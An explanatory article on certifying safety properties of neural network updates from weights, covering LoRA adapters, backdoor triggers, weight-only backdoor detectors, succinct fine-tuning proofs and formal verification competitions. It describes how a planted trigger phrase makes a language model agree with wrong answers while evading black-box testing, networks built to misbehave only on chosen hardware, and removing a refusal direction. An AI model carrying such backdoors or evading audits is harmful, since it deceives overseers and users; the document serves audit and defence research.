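# Can any safety property of a model change be certified from its weights alone?

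## What is being certified, and what counts as weights alone

A neural network is a mathematical function that depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. Developers train the network by running it on examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Most models keep changing after that. A company may fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) or edit some weights directly, and then release the result. A regulator, a customer or a website that hosts thousands of models may have to decide whether to trust the new version with little more than two files, the old weights and the new ones. Certifying a safety property of the change from its weights alone means proving, from those files, that the new version has the property.

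### Weights, adapters and the weight difference

A feed-forward network, the simplest kind, has one matrix of weights for each layer. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer as three steps: multiplying the input by the layer's matrix, adding a fixed list of numbers (the bias), and applying a simple function to the result. That function is often ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Each layer's output becomes the next layer's input. The arrangement of layers and the choice of functions make up the architecture, which together with the weights determines the output for every input.

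One of Bollig's examples is small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, three intermediate values and one output, and all its biases are zero. The network computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the total is x₁ when x₁ is the larger input and x₂ otherwise. The network returns the maximum of its two inputs. Now suppose an update wipes out the first row of the first layer's matrix:

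```
 old weights W₀      new weights W       difference ΔW = W − W₀
    1   -1              0    0                -1    1
    0    1              0    1                 0    0
    0   -1              0   -1                 0    0
```

The new network returns x₂, whatever x₁ is. Both versions return 5 on the input (2, 5), but on (5, 2) the old version returns 5 and the new one returns 2.

In this example, the weight difference ΔW is the column (1, 0, 0) times the row (−1, 1), so it has rank 1. A sum of r such products has rank at most r. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) applies this to fine-tuning by freezing the base matrix W₀ and training only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the weight difference. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width the paper gives for the language model GPT-3, a rank-4 difference takes about 98,000 numbers, compared with 151 million for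 the full matrix. The stored file for one fine-tuned version of GPT-3 shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. People call such a file an adapter and share it separately from the base model. They can also add BA to W₀ and distribute the sum, and an auditor who has the base model can then recover ΔW by subtraction.

### Kinds of property

A structural property concerns the weights as numbers. One example is "ΔW has rank 1 and two non-zero entries". Another is the size of the change, usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared entries (the Frobenius norm), which here is about 1.41. A behavioural property concerns what the network returns, whatever weights produce it. An example is "the output is never smaller than either input", which is true of the old network but not the new one.

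The size or rank of a weight update does not determine how much it changes behaviour. For example, swapping the first two rows of the old network's matrix leaves its function unchanged. The output layer gives both intermediate values the same weight, so the network still returns the maximum on every input. Yet this ΔW has four non-zero entries and a norm of about 3.16, more than twice that of the update that broke the function. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of such rearrangements, which change the weights but not the function. A low rank also doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. The AI company Thinking Machines found in *LoRA Without Regret* that rank-1 adapters learned as much as full fine-tuning when it trained models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers.

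A vendor might promise a hospital regulator that an update is a rank-8 adapter on the approved base model, which is a structural property relevant to safety. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, formalise such promises as limits on the norm of ΔW, its rank, or the number of weights that changed. They state that a model can stay within the limit and still behave badly. A behavioural property would be that the updated model never gives instructions for making a nerve agent, whatever the prompt. The verdict on a behavioural property should not depend on how the weights are written down, and with some methods it doesn't. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) applies model checking, an automated search through the states a system can reach, to small decision-making networks. The technique checks the function a network computes,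 so rewriting the weights without altering that function leaves the verdict unchanged.

Some safety claims are about a model's history or deployment rather than its structure or behaviour. "Nobody trained this model on patient records" is about history, and "the model now answering users is the one that passed the audit" is about deployment. Such claims can be true of one copy of the weights and false of another, because two developers can reach identical weights through different training, and identical files can run on different servers under different instructions.

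### Backdoors, the recurring test case

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to the user's suggestion. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, but it answers Quito when the phrase comes first. When such a backdoor works, the model agrees with the user on nearly every prompt that contains the trigger, and its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%.

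Ordinary testing has little chance of finding the phrase. The model reads text as tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. There are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences. Trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 185 years, and the tester does not know that the length is four. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, an open model whose developers planted a harmless nine-token Latin trigger that switches its output from English to French. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists backdoors among the failures that input-output testing does not reliably detect.

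Accidental failures can be rare too. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that a model may look safe in a small trial and then reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. If one request in ten million goes wrong, a test of 10,000 prompts will miss the problem 99.9% of the time, but a service with a billion requests a day will have about a hundred failures daily. Jones and colleagues can forecast some such failures from the largest failure probabilities in a test sample, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. The forecasts work if the test prompts resemble later traffic. A backdoor is worse, because the attacker picks a trigger that test prompts are unlikely to contain and can then send it on purpose.

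Proving that a model has no backdoor is also much harder than proving that it has one. Someone who finds the trigger phrase can share it, and anyone can then check it by running the model with and without the phrase. To prove absence, an auditor has to rule out every possible input as a trigger.

### Two readings of "weights alone"

Writers on auditing classify auditors by what they can access. In the scheme of Casper and colleagues, black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the internal activations and the freedom to fine-tune the model. Training data, documentation and deployment details belong to a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead counts the training data and the training pipeline as part of white-box access. "Weights alone" is narrower than either definition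 of white-box access, and it can be read in two ways.

Under the permissive reading, which we can call unrestricted analysis, the auditor has no training data and no record of how the model was produced, but may compute anything, including running the model on any input. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes this approach. It extracts the dominant directions of the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, then monitors the running model along those directions.

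Under the stricter reading, called static reading, the auditor may compute on the suspect model's weights but not run the model on any input. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, adopt this rule for screening adapters on public repositories, where there are thousands of files to check and nobody knows which inputs to try. Khilar adds a security reason, which is that running the suspect model means executing untrusted software. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tries both approaches on the same adapters. One of its detectors runs each adapter on a set of probe inputs, needs more compute with every probe, and depends on some probes falling near the unknown trigger. The other computes simple statistics from the matrices A and B.

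Even these methods use slightly more than the suspect model's weights. Khilar's method never runs the suspect model, but it runs the trusted base model once and needs a handful of clean fine-tunes for comparison. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrate on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

Forbidding auditors to run the suspect model limits their methods but not the information they have. The weights and architecture fix the input-output function, so the files already determine how the model would respond to a question that begins with "Quartz ledger:", whether or not anyone runs it. A proof that no unrestricted analysis can establish some property therefore also covers auditors limited to static reading, and any static method that works is also available to auditors who can run the model.

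An auditor who has all the information about the function still faces obstacles to working out its behaviour. There are far too many inputs to try one by one, and for some architectures no algorithm can answer every question about behaviour. The auditor also needs a specification, which is a precise statement of which outputs are allowed on which inputs. Bollig can write one down for "small changes to an image do not change its label", or for "these two networks choose the same label on every input in this set". Nobody can write one down for "recognises dogs", and a person who could define in a formula which pictures show dogs would have little need for the network. "Instructions for making a nerve agent" looks at least as hard to define.

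The remaining obstacle is deployment, because real computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of operations. For example, in standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such rounding effects to build networks that behave properly in exact arithmetic but misbehave in a chosen hardware and software environment.

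### Certificates and detectors

A certificate is evidence that a checker can verify and that guarantees a property under stated assumptions. The checkers in the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) return one of three answers about a network: the property holds, the network violates it, or unknown. A checker is sound if it never certifies a model that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every model that has it. (Szász and colleagues define the words this way; the 2019 survey asks of a complete checker that it never answer "unknown".)

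A program that prints "unknown" for every model is sound, because it never certifies a bad one, but it is useless. The usefulness of a sound checker therefore depends on how many good models it certifies and how much computation it needs. A program that certifies everything is complete but just as useless, and ordinary testing is closer to the program that certifies everything. Szász and colleagues note that a search for bad inputs is a complete method if it answers "holds" whenever it finds none, because a model with no bad inputs will always pass. Such a search is unsound, and the "Quartz ledger:" model would very likely pass it too.

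Some certificates allow a tiny chance of error. Shang and colleagues call a proof system sound if no adversary with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of getting a forbidden update accepted. The bound is still a guarantee because it covers every such adversary, including one who has studied the checker.

A detector gives a weaker guarantee than a certificate. It predicts whether a property holds, and its designers measure how often it is wrong. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, for example, reduce each adapter to twenty numbers, five statistics of ΔW for each of four matrices in one layer, and fit a simple classifier that scores them. Adapters that score above a threshold are classified as poisoned. The detector made no mistakes on 50 benign and 50 poisoned test adapters for each of three base models. Its AUC, the probability that a random poisoned adapter scores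 above a random benign one, was 1.00, where 0.5 would be chance.

That is an excellent result, and for sorting through thousands of uploads it may be more useful than a sound checker that nearly always returns "unknown", but it falls well short of a certificate. With no misses among 50 poisoned adapters, the true miss rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence, and that figure applies only to adapters made in the same way as the test set. The result also depends on the assumption that the attacker does not adapt to the detector. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a sound checker, in statistical terms, as one with no missed violations. The detector missed none in its sample, whereas a soundness proof covers every model that meets the assumptions.

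The certificate then holds only if those assumptions do. *Spec2Weights* (2026) produces certificates for small networks that a language model writes from a specification, and each certificate names the inputs and arithmetic it covers. The method will also certify a network built on an outdated tax schedule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that every certification of an AI system list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety configuration, and that auditors flag or downgrade the certification when those conditions change. Fine-tuning changes the model version, so a certificate for the base model does not cover the fine-tuned model without a further argument about ΔW.

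## Certificates about the size and shape of the change

### Structural properties from the two files

An auditor with both the old and new weights can check any structural property of the change by arithmetic. The entries of ΔW give its norm and the number of changed weights, and a standard routine, singular value decomposition, gives its rank. The auditor needs no specification, training data or help from the vendor.

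Identity is the easiest property to check. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. If the hashes match, the weights are identical, and everything proved about the base model still holds as long as the same software runs the model. An auditor learns very little from a mismatch, because changing one weight alters the hash as thoroughly as retraining the whole model.

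Hashing each layer separately shows which layers changed. If the first ten layers of a feed-forward network are identical in both versions, they compute the same values on every input. A monitor that reads the tenth layer's values will therefore get the same values from both versions, even if the later layers changed.

Rank needs more care because computers round numbers. The column (1, 1.4) times the row (1, 1.4) is a matrix of rank 1 with the rows (1, 1.4) and (1.4, 1.96). Rounded to whole numbers, the rows become (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the rank is 2. This also happens when a developer adds an adapter to the base weights and stores the sum with limited precision. Subtracting the base weights then gives the adapter plus a tiny error in nearly every entry, and the exact rank is usually as high as the matrix allows. Auditors therefore have to ignore components smaller than some cut-off, which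 a rank certificate should state.

### Proofs for an auditor who cannot see the weights

Many vendors will not hand over their weights. Shang and colleagues designed succinct model difference proofs for this case. The provider of the base model publishes a commitment to it, which is a short string computed from the weights and some random numbers. Nobody can work out the weights from the string or later pass off different weights as the ones used to compute it. The fine-tuner publishes a commitment to the new weights and a proof that the two sets of weights differ only in a permitted way. The verifier, who might be a regulator, decides what is permitted by setting a maximum norm or rank for the change to each matrix, or a maximum number of changed weights. The verifier then checks the proof against the two commitments and is supposed to learn only whether the update complies.

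The rank test turns each matrix into a polynomial in two variables, X and Y. The entry in row i and column j, counting from zero, becomes the coefficient of XⁱYʲ. A matrix has rank at most r exactly when its polynomial is a sum of r products, each multiplying a polynomial in X alone by a polynomial in Y alone. For example, the update that broke the small maximum network set the first row of its matrix to zero. Its ΔW has −1 and 1 in the top row and zeros elsewhere, so its polynomial is −1 + Y. This is the single product 1 · (Y − 1), so ΔW has rank 1.

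The fine-tuner also commits to these factors. The verifier picks a random point (x, y) only after that, and the fine-tuner must supply the values of all the committed polynomials there and prove they are correct. The verifier checks that the new matrix's value minus the old one's equals the sum of the products. If the true rank is above r, the two sides are different polynomials whatever factors the fine-tuner chose, and different polynomials rarely agree at a random point. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, and about 2²⁵⁶ possible values for each of x and y, the chance of agreement is below 2⁻²⁴³.

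To prove sparsity, meaning that at most k weights changed, the fine-tuner commits to a claimed update and to a list that marks each changed weight with a 1 and every other weight with a 0. The fine-tuner then proves that the marks add up to at most k and that the claimed update is zero wherever the mark is 0. The verifier draws a random multiplier for every weight and checks that the real and claimed updates give the same weighted sum. An undeclared change to even one weight would almost certainly make the sums differ.

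The norm test can accept an update with four times the permitted norm. It adds up all the entries of ΔW with randomly chosen signs, repeats this m times, and accepts if every sum stays below a threshold. In the experiments, m is 40 and the tolerated error is 0.005. By the paper's formulas, the threshold is then about 4.4ε, where ε is the permitted norm, and an accepted update should have norm at most about 1.35ε. But if the fine-tuner changes a single weight by 4ε, the norm is 4ε and every signed sum is either 4ε or −4ε, so the test always accepts. The proof sketch uses an inequality that limits how often the sums are large, but the guarantee requires one that limits how often they are small. Shang and colleagues report rejecting 498 of 500 updates with norm 1.5ε, but the published threshold would accept most such updates. The test looks repairable, because the verifier could instead limit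 the average squared sum, whose expected value is exactly the squared norm.

The proofs are small and quick to check. Shang and colleagues give these costs for one matrix with 4,096 rows and columns:

| Property | Proof size | Time to check | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank at most 8 | 2.2 KB | 0.02 ms | 28.6 s |
| At most 100 changed weights | 15 KB | 0.10 ms | 49.4 s |
| Norm at most ε | 67 KB | 0.39 ms | 19.2 s |

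For all of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, the proofs took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 ms to check, and their total size was 1.7 MB. Sending ΔW would have taken 216 MB and revealed it. These figures come from a prototype that only simulates the polynomial commitments, so a real system's timings would differ. A general-purpose proof system can certify the norm exactly with a 192-byte proof, but Shang and colleagues estimate that producing it would take about 11 hours for a single matrix of this size.

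Shang and colleagues also state a theorem that, without structure such as low rank, proofs must grow in proportion to n, the number of weights. It covers policies that let a fixed fraction of the weights change arbitrarily, and proofs that must withstand a fine-tuner with unlimited computing power. They assume that two people who each hold a list of n numbers need a message of length proportional to n to learn whether their lists differ in at most t places or in at least 3t. This is false when t is a fixed fraction of n, because one person can send the values at a thousand random positions and the other can compare them with their own list to estimate what share differ. The theorem might still be true, but the published argument doesn't establish it. Even if true, it would not rule out the 192-byte proofs, which only have to withstand realistic computing power.

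Even a flawless difference proof does not show how the fine-tuner arrived at the new weights or that the base model was safe. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes another kind of proof, which shows that a declared training program produced the weights from a public starting model and a committed dataset, but only the trainer can create that proof.

The largest gap in these certificates is that they don't show how the model's behaviour changes. In the maximum network, the update that broke the function is smaller and sparser than the harmless row swap, and both have rank 1. If the swap meets a limit on norm, rank or sparsity, so does the harmful update. The poisoned adapters that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues screened would also meet a limit on rank, because they are low-rank by construction.

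### From the size of a change to its effect

A limit on the size of a change implies something about behaviour if the auditor also knows how strongly each layer can amplify its input. Suppose a feed-forward network has L layers, no biases, and an activation function that, like ReLU, maps zero to zero and never increases the distance between two inputs. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. It never exceeds the Frobenius norm, so a certificate that limits the Frobenius norm of ΔW also limits its spectral norm. Suppose also that each layer's matrix has spectral norm at most s before and after the update, and that the update changes each matrix by at most ε in spectral norm.

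Now give both versions the same input x, and let eᵢ be the distance between their values after layer i. Two things can push the values apart at that layer. The versions receive different inputs from the layer before, which contributes at most s · eᵢ₋₁. They also apply different matrices, which contributes at most ε times the size of the old network's values at that point, and those values have size at most sⁱ⁻¹‖x‖. Together,

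eᵢ ≤ s · eᵢ₋₁ + ε · sⁱ⁻¹ · ‖x‖.

Since e₀ is zero, the distance is at most ε‖x‖ after one layer, 2sε‖x‖ after two and 3s²ε‖x‖ after three. After all L layers it is at most

L · s^(L−1) · ε · ‖x‖.

With 24 layers and ε = 0.001, the result depends almost entirely on s:

| Largest spectral norm s | Bound on the output change, as a multiple of ‖x‖ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | about 270 |
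| 2 | about 200,000 |

A cleverer derivation could not tighten the bound much, because some networks nearly reach it. Consider a network with a single weight in each of its 24 layers, all equal to 1.999, and an update that raises them all to 2. On the input 1, the outputs differ by about 200,170, and the bound is about 201,330. To get a much better guarantee, an auditor has to use more than L, s and ε. For example, researchers can certify a safe region of weight space around a particular network by analysing its actual weights.

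The bound is useful for networks whose developers kept every layer's norm close to 1 or below. For other networks, it is usually too loose to be informative. In the GPT-2 test, Shang and colleagues allowed each of 24 feed-forward matrices to change by a norm of up to 3.0. Even if those matrices formed a network of their own with s = 1, the formula would limit the change in output only to 72 times the input norm, while the outputs of two such networks can never differ by more than twice the input norm. GPT-2 also has attention layers, which multiply computed values by one another, and the derivation doesn't cover them. Shang and colleagues warn that bounds of this type can be conservative.

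Even a small output change can alter behaviour. If the network outputs a list of scores and picks the highest, a change of at most δ cannot alter the choice when the top score leads by more than about 1.41δ, but it can when the lead is smaller. A language model makes such a choice for every token it writes.

### Small changes with large effects

The worst case may be rare, so the size of the change could still be a useful warning sign in practice. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, tested this while studying whether language models follow a passage in the prompt that contradicts what they have memorised. Across ten training runs, the correlation between how far the weights moved and how much this behaviour changed was 0.54, or 0.60 by rank, and neither was statistically significant.

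With ten runs, an ordinary correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so a moderate link may well exist. The order of the runs is stronger evidence against the screen. Both control runs, which used supervised fine-tuning on passages without contradictions, ranked above both runs that used direct preference optimisation (DPO), even though DPO had a much larger effect. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the control raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 55.8% to 58.3%, while DPO raised it to 64.6%. On questions of the kind used in its training, DPO raised the share from 58.6% to 96.4%. An auditor who examined the largest weight changes first would have looked at the controls before the DPO models.

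The number of changed weights is no better as a certificate. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab at MIT asked the language model GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of space. Astra could read the weights and was allowed 50 test runs on practice problems. It traced the repetition to one direction in the values that two layers write, and subtracted that direction from 64 columns in each. The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model, and raised the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. Every changed column moved along the same direction, so the change to each matrix also has rank 1.

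Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, which found a different edit. Changing 6,144 weights, about 0.0008% of the model, raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1%. The edit made the model less likely to write "Wait" and more likely to end its reasoning. It also scaled down all the output scores, which makes the choice of tokens more random. The scaling alone, which changed 1,024 weights, raised the score to 20.9%. Kundu doesn't give the norm of either edit, so these results count against limits on sparsity and rank but don't show whether a norm limit would have worked.

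Both edits removed an obstacle to the model's existing mathematical ability and taught it no new mathematics. In Kundu's tests, every answer the original model finished was already correct, and no edit helped a second model that rarely repeats itself. This pattern is familiar in safety research. Kundu compares Astra's edit to work by Arditi and colleagues, who in 2024 stopped language models from refusing harmful requests by removing a single direction.

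## Proving how one network behaves on every input in a region

Since a small weight change can have a large effect, a guarantee about behaviour has to come from analysing the updated network itself. Formal verification tools try to prove claims of this form:

for every input x in a region D, the output f(x) lies in a set S.

The auditor chooses the specification, which consists of D and S. D is usually a list of ranges, one for each input. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give adversarial robustness as perhaps the most famous example. In that case, D contains every input within a distance ε of a given image, and S contains the outputs that give the same label as the original image.

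A proof of such a claim covers far more inputs than anyone could test. An image in the CIFAR-10 dataset consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. If each number may go up or down by 1, D contains more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images.

### Interval bounds

The methods are easiest to follow on a network with one input and two ReLU units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between −1 and 2.

The output is 0 when x is below 0, rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. Its true range is therefore [0, 1], and a verifier has to establish this from the weights.

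Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least compute, passes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for one layer. If the input ranges have centres μ and radii r, a layer with matrix W and bias b produces ranges with centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. ReLU is then applied to the two ends of each range.

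In the example, the input has centre 0.5 and radius 1.5. The two units receive x and x − 1, which lie in [−1, 2] and [−2, 1]. After ReLU the ranges are [0, 2] and [0, 1]. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a final bound of [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2].

This bound is correct but three times as wide as the true range, because interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they could vary independently. An output of −1 would need both ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, and ReLU(x − 1) = 1, which requires x = 2, so no x produces it. If the specification requires that the output is never negative, a verifier that uses only intervals has to return "unknown", although the specification holds.

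### Linear bounds

A tighter method bounds each unit by straight lines in x, so that terms can cancel when the network combines the units. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l is positive the output is z, and if u is negative the output is 0. If the range includes both signs, the unit is unstable, and the verifier encloses it between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Both units in the example are unstable, with ranges [−1, 2] and [−2, 1], which gives

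αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)/3

β(x − 1) ≤ ReLU(x − 1) ≤ (x + 1)/3.

Subtracting the second unit's upper line from the first unit's lower line gives a lower bound on f of αx − (x + 1)/3. With α = 1/3, the x terms cancel and leave −1/3. In the same way, β = 2/3 gives an upper bound of 4/3. The linear method therefore bounds f within [−1/3, 4/3], compared with [−1, 2] for intervals.

The improvement depends on the slopes. Setting both to 0, or both to 1, gives [−1, 2] again. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound whenever the search stops.

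### Splitting into cases

The true range comes from considering separately whether each unit is active, meaning that its input is positive:

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | x | 0 | x |
| 1 to 2 | x | x − 1 | 1 |

Together the three cases give [0, 1]. A fourth combination, with only the second unit active, cannot occur because x would have to be both below 0 and above 1.

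The verifier gets tighter bounds by keeping the linear expressions. In the last row, x − (x − 1) is exactly 1, but plain intervals would give [1, 2] minus [0, 1], which is [0, 2]. Cutting the input range into smaller pieces tightens the interval bounds only slowly. On a piece of width w within this row, intervals give [1 − w, 1 + w], so proving that the output never exceeds 1.01 takes a hundred pieces. Each additional input multiplies the number of pieces.

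Listing every combination of active and inactive units is also infeasible for large networks, since 100 unstable units have about 10³⁰ combinations. Branch and bound avoids checking most of them. The verifier first computes linear bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the claim. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, by fixing one unit as active or inactive or by halving the range of one input, and repeats this on each part.

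The example needs one split, at x = 0. To the left of 0, both units are inactive and f(x) = 0. To the right, the first unit's output is x, and the second unit's input lies in [−1, 1]. The linear bounds for the second unit are now x − 1 ≤ ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x/2, so f(x) lies between x/2 and 1. The bounds on f(x) are within [0, 1] on both sides, so the verifier doesn't need to split again at x = 1.

Another approach hands the problem to a general-purpose solver. For each unstable ReLU with input z and output y, the verifier adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

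y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the inequalities force y = z, and if a = 0, they force y = 0. The solver then looks for an input in D whose output lies outside S, and the claim holds if no such input exists. Allowing a to take any value between 0 and 1 turns the inequalities back into linear bounds, so the two approaches are closely related. NeuralSAT, another competition entrant, borrows a technique from logic solvers: it records impossible combinations, such as "second unit active, first inactive", so the search never revisits them.

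All these methods can be slow in the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete for common networks and properties. How long a proof takes in practice depends largely on how many units are unstable and how many of them the verifier has to split.

A finished search could also serve as a certificate in the strict sense, with evidence that someone else can check. In the example, the evidence would be the split at 0 and the lines used on each side. A small program could recompute the bounds and confirm that the two pieces cover the whole region. The competition does not yet require such evidence, which Ladner and colleagues call a longer-term goal, so anyone who relies on a "holds" verdict has to trust the tool that produced it.

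### What current tools can verify

VNN-COMP, the competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, has run every year since 2020. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 16 benchmark sets in its main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 benchmark sets, with 3,373 problems in total. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit.

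α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 problems, or 94%. It proved 1,982 claims and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck was close behind with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. These are some of α,β-CROWN's results:

| Task | Weights per network | Inputs | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
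| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Classifying CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Classifying TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Classifying ImageNet images | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The largest network in the table was not the hardest to verify. Some of its 18 specifications let only one pixel change, which leaves most units stable. The transformers are tiny by comparison, but the benchmark's designers removed every image that simple linear bounds could settle. The CIFAR-100 set also leaves out easy images, so these solve rates don't apply to typical images.

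Progress on the aircraft networks is easier to measure, because the properties date from 2017. Each network has 300 ReLU units and chooses a turn advisory from five measurements. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them.

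For small controllers, D can be the entire range of states in which the system operates. One benchmark set contains 12 safety claims of this kind for control tasks with two to six state variables, and α,β-CROWN proved six and refuted the other six. For networks with thousands of inputs, D is normally a small neighbourhood of one example. A proof that tiny pixel changes cannot alter a label therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor triggered by a bright sticker, because the image with the sticker lies outside D.

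The two sentence classifiers are the most relevant to chatbot safety. One recognises when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, and the other recognises medical questions. The benchmark's designers generated rephrasings of each sentence, used a language model to turn each into a list of numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. But a counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a rephrasing that the designers didn't think of may lie outside the box. Both problems come from the specification, so better verifiers can't fix them.

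### How far to trust a verdict

The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable check for a proof. When tools disagree, they reject a "holds" verdict only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample.

SobolBox shows how much this rule can miss. It samples inputs, searches for more extreme outputs near the most promising samples, and can return "holds" if the outputs it found meet the specification. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. SobolBox still earned full marks on two benchmark sets, where it returned a total of 79 "holds" verdicts. On a third set, the organisers penalised two of its answers. By the definitions of certificates and detectors, SobolBox is a detector when it returns "holds", even though it competes against provers.

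A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT received full marks because nobody found a counterexample. But the designers had already removed most images for which a strong attack could find one, and they warn that the problem set may not expose unsound tools. The organisers also penalised ten of ACT's answers on other problem sets. The score is therefore weak evidence that ACT proved all 200 claims, though they may well be true.

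A better way to test verifiers is to plant counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss. On the benchmark built this way, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and received one penalty, while NeuralSAT received eight penalties. The organisers penalise missing or invalid counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts, so a penalty does not always mean a false proof.

### Training networks to be easy to verify

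Whether a method succeeds can depend on how the weights express a function. The example network computes the same function as

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for this version. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2], so 1 − ReLU(x) lies in [−1, 1], the outer ReLU gives [0, 1], and subtracting from 1 gives [0, 1]. A verifier that uses only intervals would certify g and return "unknown" for f, although they behave identically. Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify. ReluSplitter, a program used to create one of the benchmark sets, does this by producing an equivalent network with more unstable units.

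Developers can train networks to have weights more like those of g. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) were among the first to do this, in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, at the same time as Kolter and Wong. Earlier defences trained networks against particular attacks, and stronger attacks often broke them. Raghunathan and colleagues instead trained networks to reduce an upper bound on the damage any attack could do.

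The method applies to networks with one hidden layer. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the gap between two labels' scores can change by at most ε times the gap's largest possible gradient, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The gradient depends on which hidden units are active. The method lets each unit be anywhere between inactive and active, independently of the others, and bounds the largest gradient with a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. This bound on the gradient depends only on the weights, so the same computation applies to every image.

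Raghunathan and colleagues added the bound to the training objective, so that the network learned to classify digits while keeping the bound small. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the resulting network misclassified 4.2% of the unmodified test images. The certificate guarantees that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, can raise the error above 35%.

Most successors use intervals. During training, they compute a lower bound on how far the correct label's score exceeds each of the others (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026) and adjust the weights to raise that bound. Intervals give the loosest bound, but training can change the weights until it is no longer loose. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, all recent state-of-the-art methods of this kind rely on interval bounds.

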